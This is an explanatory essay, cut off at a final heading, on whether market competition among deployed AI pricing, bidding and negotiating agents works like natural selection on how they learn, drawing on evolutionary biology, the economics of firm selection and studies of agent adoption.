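# Does market competition among AI agents act as evolutionary selection on how they learn?

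## What would it mean for a market to select how AI agents learn?

Many firms now let software set their prices, place their advertising bids or bargain with their suppliers, and they keep, copy, adjust or retire that software according to its results. Some economists and AI researchers have compared this process to evolution by natural selection, in which a population of organisms changes because some kinds leave more offspring than others. The comparison is most interesting when applied to how an agent learns and how it reacts when a rival does something unexpected, which prices alone do not reveal. If firms keep the agents that earn most, and some ways of learning earn more than others, competition could spread those ways of learning through a market without any firm intending it. Whether this happens depends partly on facts about firms and software, and partly on definitions that biologists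 and game theorists developed long before pricing agents were sold.

### What the agents do

A deployed agent is a software system that sets prices, bids or negotiates for a firm with little or no approval of each step. Amazon gives its marketplace sellers a simple one for free. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, a seller picks a rule and a minimum price, and the tool reprices the goods around the clock, with most updates taking under 15 minutes. The rule can set the price below, at or above a reference price, such as the lowest offer in the store.

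Some AI agents bid in the auctions that decide which advertisements appear beside search results. Google's *Smart Bidding* is a family of strategies in which Google's AI sets a separate bid in every auction, using signals such as the searcher's device, location and time of day. The advertiser supplies a goal, such as a target cost per sale.

Negotiating agents trade offers with a counterparty until the two sides agree or give up. Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone already use them for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* notes that a person at Maersk still approves the final agreement, so Maersk's agent is a borderline case under the definition.

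Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for $30, each through a pricing agent, and a third shop drops its price to $28. One agent follows a rule to match the lowest price and is at $28 within minutes. The other watches sales volume, stays at $30, and cuts only once kettles start to pile up. Amazon offers both kinds of rule. A shopper comparing the two shops the day before the undercut would have found no difference. The agents differ in their learning disposition, which is the stable way an agent turns experience into changed behaviour, such as how fast it adapts, whom it copies and when it yields. These two dispositions are crude because a person set them by hand. An agent built on machine learning has subtler ones, such as how many lost sales it takes to shift its estimate of demand.

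In game theory, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) breaks a learning rule into four parts: the strategy a player starts with, the way it comes up with alternatives, the objectives by which it judges them, and the priority among those objectives at any moment. The paper compares two rules in a repeated game where each player can give up a small amount of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. A "selfish" learner adopts a change only if it raises its own payoff. The other learner tries to raise the two players' joint payoff when they are doing about equally well, and to close the gap between them when they are not. Two selfish learners that started out refusing to help each other kept refusing. When one of the two used the other rule, the pair reliably ended up cooperating from the same starting point.

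### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form and behaviour, those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. These conditions are called variation, fitness and inheritance for short, and while all three hold, the population will change. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

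Variation in a market means that the competing agents differ in learning disposition. They can differ because firms choose different settings, rent different models or write different system prompts (the standing instructions a language model receives before it acts). Prompts alone can make agents behave very differently. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had contestants write prompts for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. One contestant told an agent to win by ruthless tactics, and another told an agent to behave like a therapist. Variation can also disappear, for example when one vendor (a company that rents agents to many client firms) supplies a whole market with the same product on the same settings.

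An agent's fitness is the rate at which firms keep and copy it. Profit affects fitness only to the extent that firms consider profit when deciding which agents to keep. Selection doesn't require any firm to go bankrupt. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria multiplying in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one divides faster, selection is occurring. Similarly, a pricing agent could spread through a booming market where every seller survives, just because new sellers pick it more often than other agents.

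Inheritance is the passing of traits to successors. Software can do this more faithfully than DNA, because a firm can copy a settings file without a single error. But it can also do it less faithfully, because a firm may move its old system prompt to a new model that responds differently to the same words, and the disposition is then lost even though the text is unchanged. Lewontin left the mechanism open and said that cultural inheritance would do, so a manager's imitation of a competitor's pricing rule also counts as a kind of inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the thing that makes copies of itself from the "interactor", the thing that meets the environment as a whole. Firms copy an agent's configuration (model, settings, prompt), while rivals and customers meet the running agent. Habits that an agent picked up over a year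 of dealing with one supplier will not reach its successor unless the firm copies those too.

The three conditions are easy to meet. *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will breed selfish AI systems, stresses that a process can meet them to different degrees. One of the paper's dimensions is how much traits pass from parent to child rather than between unrelated lineages. When firms borrow freely from competitors, traits spread between lineages, and the more this happens, the less the theory of natural selection helps explain the result.

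### Three levels of change

Suppose 100 sellers use pricing agents, half of which match a competitor's price cut quickly and half slowly. A year later, market prices are quite different. Several processes could have caused the change, and only some of them are selection on how the agents tend to learn.

The agents may have adapted during use. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* advertises "adaptive learning at the query level", and Maersk's negotiating agent got better prices after more rounds with a given supplier. Here each agent's behaviour changes but its way of learning doesn't, so there are still 50 quick agents and 50 slow ones.

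Sellers may have replaced their agents. If ten sellers drop a slow agent and install a quick one, the split between quick and slow agents goes from 50–50 to 60–40, with the same 100 sellers still trading. This is selection if the sellers switched because of how the agents had performed, or because they saw quick agents doing well elsewhere.

The mix of agents may also have changed because some firms grew and others failed. Ten sellers with slow agents might close and ten newcomers with quick ones replace them, or every seller might stay open while those with quick agents go from 50% to 60% of all sales. Economists had a theory of this kind of change long before AI, based on the routines, or regular ways of doing things, that firms keep as they expand.

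Replacement of agents within firms and competition between firms may favor different agents. Lewontin described a mould in which mutant particles crowd out normal ones inside the cell, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. Similarly, a retailer that keeps whichever pricing agent sells the most units could fail if that agent does so by cutting the margin the retailer needs to survive.

The outcome also depends on how often learning rules change relative to strategies. In the work by McAvoy and colleagues, players adapt their strategies under a fixed learning rule and occasionally switch rules according to how successful the rules are. When rules changed about as often as strategies, evolution favoured selfish learning. When rules changed more slowly, the other kind of learner routinely invaded a selfish population. If an agent adjusts every 15 minutes and its firm reviews the software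 once a year, rules change slowly relative to strategies. That may not be true if the firm swaps agents every week.

### The replicator equation

The standard model of selection needs only one line. Let x be the share of type 1 in a population of two types, let f₁ and f₂ be the fitness of each, and let f̄ be the average, x·f₁ + (1 − x)·f₂. After one round of copying,

new x = x · f₁ / f̄

A type's share therefore grows when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. If two types start with equal shares and earn payoffs of 12 and 10, the average is 11, and the first type's share rises to 50% × 12/11 = 54.5% after one round and 59.0% after two. The ratio of the first type to the second grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so the first type reaches 86% after ten rounds and passes 99% after 26. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published a continuous-time version in 1978, dx/dt = x(f₁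 − f̄), where x is the first type's share, f₁ is its payoff and f̄ is the average payoff. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund's 1983 paper *Replicator dynamics* gave the model its usual name.

For deployed agents, a round is the time firms take to reconsider which agents they run. Twenty-six rounds is about two years if they do so monthly and 26 years if they do so annually. The example also assumes that fitness depends only on market payoff. If firms choose agents mostly on other grounds, like subscription cost or ease of use, and these add 100 to the fitness of both types, the totals become 112 and 110. The first type's share then rises from 0.5 to 0.505 in one round and takes about 255 rounds to reach 99%. How quickly the higher-earning type spreads therefore depends on how much weight firms give to earnings.

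### A market with two sellers

The payoffs in the example above are fixed, but in real competition they depend on who else is competing. In a simple textbook market, for example, two sellers offer the same good and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 14 minus their total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. If the sellers produce q₁ and q₂, the first seller's profit is q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

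A seller whose rival produces q₂ units earns most by producing (12 − q₂)/2. Both sellers do this at once only when each produces 4 units, which sets the price at 6 and earns each seller 16. Neither can gain by changing its output alone, so 6 is the Nash price. If they acted together as a monopolist, each would produce 3 units, the price would be 8, and each would earn 18. That arrangement is fragile because a seller whose rival sticks to 3 units can produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, leaving the rival 13.5. At the other extreme, the competitive price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

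| Outcome | Output per seller | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Nash | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Competitive | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Any price above 6 in this market is supracompetitive. The sellers here choose quantities, whereas Amazon's tool sets prices, because this simplification keeps the three benchmarks distinct. If two sellers of identical goods chose prices and every buyer went to the cheaper one, undercutting would push the Nash price down to 2, and two of the benchmarks would be the same.

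### Evolutionary stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy does worse and dies out. If E(A, B) is what A earns against B, then S is stable when, for every alternative M, either E(S, S) is greater than E(M, S), or the two are equal and E(S, M) is greater than E(M, M). The second condition covers a newcomer that does as well as S against the majority but worse than S against other newcomers.

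In a large population of sellers who meet in random pairs in the market above, producing 4 is stable because sellers who all produce 4 earn 16 each, while a newcomer who produces 3 or 5 earns 15. If all produce 3, they earn 18 each, but a newcomer who produces 4 earns 20, so producing 4 spreads until everyone earns 16. Selection favors the better-paid type at every step but leaves the whole population poorer. This reasoning assumes a population so large that a newcomer's effect on its own rival barely changes the average, and many real markets have only a few sellers.

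The same definition applies when the strategies are themselves ways of learning. In this meta-game, firms pick algorithms, the algorithms play the market, and the long-run profits are the payoffs. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) analyses such a contest and shows that a learning method cannot be evolutionarily stable if it ignores the other side's payoffs and always ends up at a Nash equilibrium, whatever the game. Because such a method reliably adjusts, a rival can exploit it by sticking to one strategy and letting the learner adapt.

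### What would count as evidence

To show that a market selects learning dispositions, we would need evidence of four things. Agents in the same market would have to differ in how they respond to the same event, such as a rival undercutting their price. Their successors would have to respond more like them than like a randomly chosen agent. Firms would have to keep or copy some dispositions more often than others because of what those dispositions earned or appeared to earn. Those dispositions would then have to become more common, by more than copying alone would explain.

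Rising accuracy in a market of AI agents is not enough to show that competition caused the improvement. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 language-model agents that answered arithmetic problems. They removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced them with agents running rewritten copies of successful system prompts. They also ran a control in which they removed two random agents each round and each replacement copied a random parent. Although nothing in the control favoured accuracy, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. This was apparently because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate, but with ten runs the rise could have been chance.

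A second trap is that a trait can spread because it is correlated with another trait under selection. Across the 1,751 agents in the same experiment, accuracy and how much text an agent produced had a correlation of 0.82, so pressure on one moved the other. If firms prefer agents that are cheap to run, and those agents happen to be slow to respond to rivals, slow responses will spread. That would be a real effect of selection on how agents learn, but it would not show whether slow responses are profitable.

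Several findings would be evidence against selection. Agents might all have the same disposition because they come from the same vendor. Successors might not resemble the agents they replace. Firms might renew contracts out of habit, regardless of results. The mix of agents might change overnight when a vendor ships an update for reasons unrelated to the old version's performance in the market. Or adaptation during use might account for all the change in prices, while the ways of learning stay the same.

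Uniformity is the hardest of these to interpret. Lewontin pointed out that once a population reaches equilibrium under selection, parents and offspring no longer show any correlation in fitness. A market at that equilibrium can therefore look exactly like one where selection never acted. To tell them apart, researchers would have to introduce a few agents with a different disposition, leave firms free to copy or drop them, and see whether those agents spread, persist or disappear.

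## What does economics say about natural selection among firms?

Economists' argument about natural selection among firms grew out of a dispute about whether businesses maximize profit. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. Textbooks said they should instead compare the cost of one more unit with the revenue it would bring. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) describes how the economist Armen Alchian joined the dispute. Alchian thought it hardly mattered what businessmen had in mind, because competition would sort the firms anyway.

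### Alchian's argument

Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), began with the problem of choosing under uncertainty. When a firm cannot foresee the result of a decision, each option has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. Suppose a shop expects to make between $400 and $600 a month if it sells kettles at $30, and between $100 and $1,000 at $28. Telling the shop to maximize profit doesn't help, because either price could turn out to be more profitable. Which range the shop prefers depends on its taste for risk.

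Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, however they reached their decisions. In Alchian's words, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if none of them is doing as well as it could.

Alchian then considered firms with no intelligence at all. In his analogy, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be the next day, though none of them planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes without any traveller changing course. In the same way, a rise in wages can shift an industry towards machinery even if every employer truthfully says that wages don't affect how many people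 they hire, because firms that already used less labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The prediction is about the population of firms, so it can hold even if no single firm changes.

Firms that choose at random can also survive for a long time. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years if heirs took over. So a firm's long survival is weak evidence of skill until we know how many firms started and what risks they took. This is a problem for *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014), which draws on Alchian to argue that when profitable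 firms keep seemingly inefficient habits, such as heavy bureaucracy, their persistence is strong evidence that the habits are useful.

Alchian then brought purposeful behavior back into his account. Firms copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, which spreads customary markups and the habit of following a leader's price. They also experiment, but Alchian doubted that this would lead a firm to the best action, because a firm can't compare trials if conditions change between them. Imitation is more robust, and it also produces novelty, since a firm that copies badly sometimes stumbles on something better. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

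When the economist Edith Penrose objected to Alchian's biological analogy, he replied that his theory stood without it and that he had added it because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help. Levallois argues that Alchian's reasoning is really statistical and owes more to physics than to biology, since the behaviour of a gas is predictable even though that of each molecule is not.

### Friedman's shortcut and Winter's objection

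Milton Friedman took the idea further in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit, whether their decisions come from habit, chance or calculation, because a firm that behaves very differently from a profit maximizer will lose money and shrink, while one that happens to behave like a maximizer will prosper and expand.

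Alchian had been more careful in a footnote to his 1950 paper. He allowed that the argument might explain why models of perfect foresight sometimes predict well, but warned of the dangers of reading it that way. Competition can only select among the actions that firms try, so if no firm tries the best one, the survivors will be the firms that chose the best of the others.

Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in a Yale dissertation finished in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls building simple models of an industry under economic selection and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned. The most important, which Winter set out in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), is that a profitable firm keeps doing what made it profitable, even as it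 grows. If sellers instead picked a new pricing rule at random every month, those who did well in March would have more money in April, but their April rules would be no better on average than anyone else's. Money would move between sellers without changing the mix of rules.

Winter also pointed out that competition acts only on what firms actually do, while a decision rule also covers situations that haven't arisen. The two kettle sellers with different pricing rules both charged $30 until a third shop undercut them. If no one ever cuts prices, both sellers earn the same and selection can't favor either rule, however intense competition is.

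### Routines in Nelson and Winter's model

Winter and Richard Nelson later built a theory around what persists in firms, which *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) calls routines. A bakery's recipe is a routine, and so are its habits of ordering flour and marking down yesterday's bread. Some routines govern production with existing equipment, some govern investment, and others govern the search for better routines. Firms keep their routines because they know how to carry them out, and because changing them takes effort and upsets the people involved.

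In the book's model of economic growth, a production routine is a technique that needs certain amounts of labour and machinery per unit of output. Firms keep using the technique they have, rather than choosing the best from a list, and look for another only when results disappoint, meaning a return on capital below 16%. A firm that searches either tries variations close to its current technique or looks at what other firms are doing. The more of the industry's output a technique accounts for, the more likely the firm is to come across it. The firm switches only if the new technique looks more profitable at current wages. Firms grow by reinvesting their profits.

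In one period of a simplified version, with illustrative figures, two firms each have $1,000 of machinery and sell their output at $1 a unit. Both need $2 of machinery per unit, so each makes 500 units. Wages are $1 an hour. Firm A's technique uses 0.6 hours of labour per unit and Firm B's uses 0.7.

Firm A earns 40 cents a unit, or $200, which is a 20% return on its machinery. Firm B earns 30 cents a unit, or $150, which is 15%. Firm A keeps its technique because its return is above the 16% target, while Firm B searches for a better one. If Firm B looks at other firms, it may find A's technique and adopt it for the next period because it is cheaper. Both firms lose 4% of their machinery to wear and reinvest everything they earned, so Firm A begins the next period with $1,160 of machinery and Firm B with $1,110.

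Firm A's share of the industry has risen from 50% to 51.1%. If B never finds a better technique and wages don't change, A's share reaches 61% after ten periods. If B copies A, the better technique goes from half the industry to all of it in a single period. Imitation can therefore spread a technique much faster than the growth of successful firms can. In the full model, growth also raises wages, because expanding firms need more workers. At $1.20 an hour, A's return falls to 14% and B's to 8%, so A also has to search for a better technique, even though it hasn't changed anything.

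Nelson and Winter split an industry's response to a change in conditions into three parts. First, firms follow their existing rules, as when a shop with a markup rule raises its prices after its costs go up. Second, firms with some rules grow relative to firms with others, which Nelson and Winter call selection. Third, firms change their rules, which Nelson and Winter call search. Their "selection" is narrower than the usual sense, which also covers a firm's switch to a better-performing agent.

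Their model produced paths of output, wages and capital that broadly resembled American data for 1909 to 1949, though none of its firms maximized anything. Standard growth theory fits the same figures, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model is true. Winter later complained that economists often count such results as support for the standard theory even when the results can't distinguish it from its rivals.

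### How fast selection works, and towards what

Firms with better routines grow according to the replicator equation when each firm's growth rate is tied to its profit. Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, describe a consequence that the biologist Ronald Fisher found in 1930. If each type's fitness is fixed, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness in the population. For example, if two types have equal shares and earn 12 and 10, the variance is 1. In the discrete version, one round of copying raises the average by the variance divided by the average, from 11 to 11.09. As the better type takes over, the variance shrinks and improvement slows.

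The theorem fails when a firm's fitness depends on who else is in the market, as it usually does among sellers. Silverberg and Verspagen note that selection may then have several possible end points and need not maximize anything. Mark Schaffer showed in 1989 that in a market with few sellers, the firms that survive need not be the profit maximizers.

In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a simpler case, in which investors compete for wealth. The investors all save at the same rate and repeatedly divide their money among assets that pay off in different circumstances. Suppose one asset pays off when a coin lands heads, which happens 70% of the time, and another pays off when it lands tails. Anna knows the odds, but is cautious and always puts half of her money on each. Ben wrongly believes that the chance of heads is 60%, and puts 60% of his money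 on heads and 40% on tails. Both buy at the same market prices, so Ben's wealth relative to Anna's is multiplied by 1.2 after each head and by 0.8 after each tail. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, it has grown about 430-fold. The market has selected the investor with the wrong belief, because his split was closer to 70–30, the split that makes wealth grow fastest.

Their 2006 paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, let investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If investors can also trade insurance against every possible event, survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, and no longer on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient investors, those with more accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. The paper extends this to investors who learn. An investor who starts out treating the truth as possible and updates beliefs by the rules of probability outlasts one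 whose beliefs never converge on the truth. If two investors both learn this way, the one with fewer unknown quantities to estimate wins, because each extra unknown makes beliefs somewhat less accurate while the investor is learning.

This result is the closest this literature comes to a theorem about selection on how agents learn. It implies that competition would favour agents that start with a simple, correct model of their market over flexible ones that learn everything from scratch. But it holds only when people can insure against every risk. Blume and Easley show that without such insurance, the market can favour investors with less accurate beliefs. A kettle seller can't buy insurance against a rival's price cut, so the most accurate pricing agent isn't guaranteed to win.

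*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) addresses Friedman's claim directly. When firms can grow only out of retained earnings, as in Nelson and Winter's model, selection favours profit maximizers. But the economy may still not settle on an efficient use of its resources, because prices keep changing as firms expand and contract.

### What selection looks like among real factories

A less efficient firm can also earn as much profit as a more efficient one. Suppose two bakeries use the same labour, ovens and flour. One bakes 100 loaves and sells them at $1.00 each. The other bakes 80 and sells them at $1.25 each, because it has loyal customers or no competitor nearby. Each takes in $100, so a statistician who sees only revenue would judge them equally productive.

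Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the two in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They used US manufacturing censuses taken every five years from 1977 to 1997, with more than 17,000 observations of plants making 11 simple products, including white bread, block ice, ready-mixed concrete and gasoline. The censuses recorded physical quantities as well as sales for these products, so they could measure how much each plant produced from its inputs. They also estimated how much demand each plant faced at a given price, using differences in efficiency to isolate price differences unrelated to customers' tastes.

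More efficient plants charged lower prices (the correlation between physical productivity and price was about −0.54), so measuring productivity by revenue misses much of their advantage. Both efficiency and strong demand made a plant less likely to close in the following five years, but demand mattered much more. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand was roughly 5 percentage points less likely to close, compared with about 1 point for the same difference in efficiency. Demand was also more persistent, with about 90% of a plant's advantage carrying over from one year to the next, compared with about 80% for efficiency. New plants were a little more efficient than established ones but charged lower prices and had weaker demand.

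These estimates come from factories in an older economy and don't directly measure anything about software, but the problem they reveal applies fully to deployed agents. If shops with loyal customers survive and their agents survive with them, a survey of surviving agents will reflect whatever those shops happened to install. An agent that handles rivals badly could spread because it works for a popular brand. To learn whether the agent's disposition contributed, a researcher would have to compare agents across shops with similar demand, or swap agents within one shop.

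### What an agent's routine consists of

Applying Nelson and Winter's theory to AI agents requires deciding which part of an agent corresponds to the routine. A language-model agent has several parts, and some are easier to copy than others. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, usually belong to a vendor. The firm writes the system prompt. The agent's tools let it read stock levels or post prices, and its data include past sales and any notes it keeps from earlier dealings. People usually set its limits and sometimes overrule it.

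| Part | Copying within the firm | Copying by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact, if the vendor allows it | Easy if the rival rents the same model |
| System prompt | Exact and nearly free | Hard, unless it leaks |
| Tools | Easy on the same systems | Slow, since the rival's systems differ |
| Data | Easy | Close to impossible |
| Human overseers | Slow, through training | Possible by hiring them |

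An agent's routine is better understood as its whole working configuration than as its system prompt alone. That configuration includes the model, the prompt, the tools, the data the agent draws on and the habits of the people around it. The prompt looks most like a routine because the firm writes it, keeps it and can hand it on, but Nelson and Winter insisted that a routine is what an organization does, and that a manual captures only part of it. A disposition such as "match a price cut only when stock piles up" may need a line in the prompt, a tool that reports stock, and a manager who doesn't panic and override the agent early on.

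Agents are in some respects much easier to copy than human routines. A retailer that opens a new branch has to train staff, who will do things a little differently from those at the old one. But it can run identical copies of a good pricing agent in every branch the same day. It can also save an old version of the agent and return to it a year later, which no firm can do with a department whose staff have left.

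Copying an agent is harder between firms, because a competitor sees only the agent's prices and offers and has to guess at the rest. If a shop cuts its price to $28, the cut doesn't show whether the agent was matching a rival or clearing stock, and a competitor that guesses wrong copies the price without the disposition behind it. This is Alchian's imperfect imitation. It may occasionally produce something better than the original, but it weakens the resemblance between parent and offspring on which selection depends. The parts a rival can't see, the data and the overseers' judgement, may also be what made the agent profitable.

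Nelson and Winter's third group of routines, those that change other routines, fits learning agents well. An agent that raises its price when sales hold up follows an operating routine. The procedure that determines how much a week of poor sales changes that behaviour belongs to the third group, and so does the firm's schedule for retraining or replacing the agent. Selection could act on either the learning procedure or the schedule. A firm with a mediocre agent and a good habit of testing new ones may outlast a firm with an excellent agent that it never reviews.

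### Where the mapping breaks

In Nelson and Winter's model, each firm owns its routines, and a routine changes one firm at a time, whereas an update from an AI agent vendor changes the routines of all its clients at once. An agent can also spread because its vendor has a good sales team.

The link between profit and growth is also looser for AI agents. In the 1982 model, a technique spreads as its owner buys machines, so its growth is limited by what the owner earned. But a firm can put a new software agent in charge of ten times as many products without building anything, whether or not the firm is profitable. Blume and Easley's result in favour of profit maximizers assumed that firms grow out of retained earnings, so it doesn't carry over to the spread of agents within firms.

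Nelson has also stressed that economies differ from nature because people often innovate and select on purpose, with good knowledge of what they are doing. A manager who reads an agent's logs may remove a bad habit before it does any harm.

Agents that are easy to copy are also easy to replace, but Winter's condition requires an agent to stay the same long enough for its results to be informative. Suppose one agent earns 2% more per week than another on average, while chance moves the weekly profit of each by about 20% in either direction. To be reasonably sure which is better, a shop that sells only kettles would have to run both side by side for about 800 weeks, or 15 years, and the vendor would withdraw both long before then. A seller that splits 1,000 product lines between the two agents could find out within two weeks, if sales of the different products rise and fall independently.

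## How do firms choose, copy, adjust and retire AI agents?

Firms rarely compare agents that carefully. Researchers know most about what firms actually do with pricing software for online shops and with general business agents built on language models, which do jobs like preparing insurance paperwork. They know much less about bidding and negotiating agents.

### Where agents come from

A small online shop can rent a pricing agent. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, found 185 such products from 130 companies. Some of the companies sell only pricing agents, while others are pricing consultants, price-monitoring services or business software firms that added an agent to what they already sold. Nearly all charge a subscription. For a shop with sales of €10,000 a month, the median price among products with a public fee in euros was €197 a month. Companies claimed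 that 55% of the products used AI and that 27% were self-learning. These are advertising claims, since the study relied mostly on the companies' own websites. The study left out software that retailers write for themselves.

Firms more often build language-model agents in-house. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems. Seventeen of the 20 teams had written the software around the model themselves, and 17 relied on closed models such as Claude or GPT, which they could use but not inspect. Fourteen used the model without further training and steered it through its prompt. In 79% of the surveyed systems, people wrote the system prompt by hand, often with help from a language model, and only 9% used software that searches for better prompts. New variants therefore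 appear about as fast as people can rewrite prompts.

Other firms assemble an agent on a platform. With HubSpot's Breeze, a customer fills in a prompt template and the platform picks the model, always one of OpenAI's (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*). AI vendors also publish blueprints for shop agents that connect to a retailer's catalogue, stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*).

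### How firms pick one

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test cases with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring after launch, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Among the surveyed systems, 39% had been compared with existing software or human workers, and for 26% the builders said there was nothing meaningful to compare with. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies. Seventeen had little confidence that a new model improved their product, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging it.

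Shops that rent pricing agents seem just as unsure of the agents' value. Calzolari and Hanspach think the wide range of fees and the many free trials reflect how hard it is to persuade customers that these agents add value. That doubt weakens the link between what an agent earns and how fast it spreads, and the figures firms do look at may not measure profit.

### An experiment on handing over prices

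Even people with good information may turn down a profitable agent. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, put 300 people in charge of simulated firms that competed in pairs. Both firms sold the same good, which cost nothing to make, to 60 computerized customers. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less, and split evenly if the prices were equal. Two firms charging 4 earned 120 each per round, but if one cut its price to 3, it took every customer and earned 180. After each round there was a 95% chance of another. Each person played five games, with a new pairing each time.

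The researchers had trained an algorithm by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action. The finished algorithm charged 4, dropped to 1 if the rival undercut it, and went back to 4 once both firms had charged 1. It did not learn during the experiment.

In the baseline treatment, 100 people set prices themselves. In the outsourcing treatment, another 100 could hand all their pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game and could not take it back until the game ended. In the recommendation treatment, the last 100 could take the algorithm's advice and overrule it in any round. All 300 practised against the algorithm first, and those who could adopt it saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment.

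On average, 53% of participants adopted the algorithm under outsourcing and 82% under recommendation. Adoption in individual games ranged from 45% to 86%, and it fell over the five games in both treatments. In the first game, the market price averaged about 3.2 under outsourcing and 2.5 in the baseline. By the fifth game, it had fallen to 2.7 under outsourcing and risen to 3.1 in the baseline, where people had learned to keep prices high on their own. Under recommendation, the fifth-game price was only 2.2.

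The decline in adoption is odd, because the algorithm paid. These are a firm's average profits per round under outsourcing:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 120 | 57 |
| Firm sets its own prices | 95 | 50 |

Players earned more on average by using the algorithm, whatever their rival did. But a player who used it against a rival who didn't could see the rival earn two-thirds more than they did. In 44 of the 127 markets with one algorithm, the human player undercut it, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. This earns the human an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from staying at 4, but it leaves the algorithm's user with only 15. Normann and colleagues conclude that these players wanted to beat their opponent. The players' behaviour fits the definition of spite, which is accepting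 a lower payoff to lower a rival's payoff by more.

So an agent lost users while earning more than the alternative, probably because people judged it by their worst games or by how much their rival earned. Managers with real money at stake over several years might be more patient than laboratory participants were over five games.

Human oversight can also change the prices that result from the same algorithm. When both firms used the algorithm, the price was always 4 under outsourcing but averaged about 2.5 under recommendation. People followed the advice to charge 4 only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game, and when the algorithm advised charging 1, they often charged more, which delayed the return to 4. Both arrangements exist in business. Normann and colleagues cite a large e-commerce firm whose algorithms set prices unless a person steps in, and hotel software that only advises.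 If two firms run identical software but only one has a manager who keeps overruling it, the firms will behave differently toward their rivals.

### How agents spread and how they end

A firm that likes its pricing agent can extend it to more products by changing a setting. How an agent spreads from one client to another depends on the vendor's business. Many repricers are standard products, and 41 of the 69 that named compatible marketplaces worked on more than one. Competing firms may therefore rent the same agent. The US Department of Justice has argued that competing hotels did this when they delegated their pricing to one provider. Vendors of language-model agents may have to customize more. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed adjusted its agent by hand for every client, and another dealt with different tools and localized dialogue in each deployment. Only part of a successful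 configuration then carries over to the next client.

A shop on a monthly subscription can drop its pricing agent cheaply, although 38 of the 185 repricers offered discounts for longer contracts. Owners of language-model agents face a different problem when the underlying model changes. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, workflows and tests become tied to a particular model's behaviour, so switching to a newer, more capable model can break a working agent. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Teams also avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to pay to repeat the training at every upgrade.

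A firm can keep an old model only while its vendor still offers it. Vendors withdraw old versions when they no longer want to maintain them, and their clients must then move to a successor. A kettle seller's profits don't affect that decision, so a forced upgrade isn't selection by the kettle market.

### Few models behind many agents

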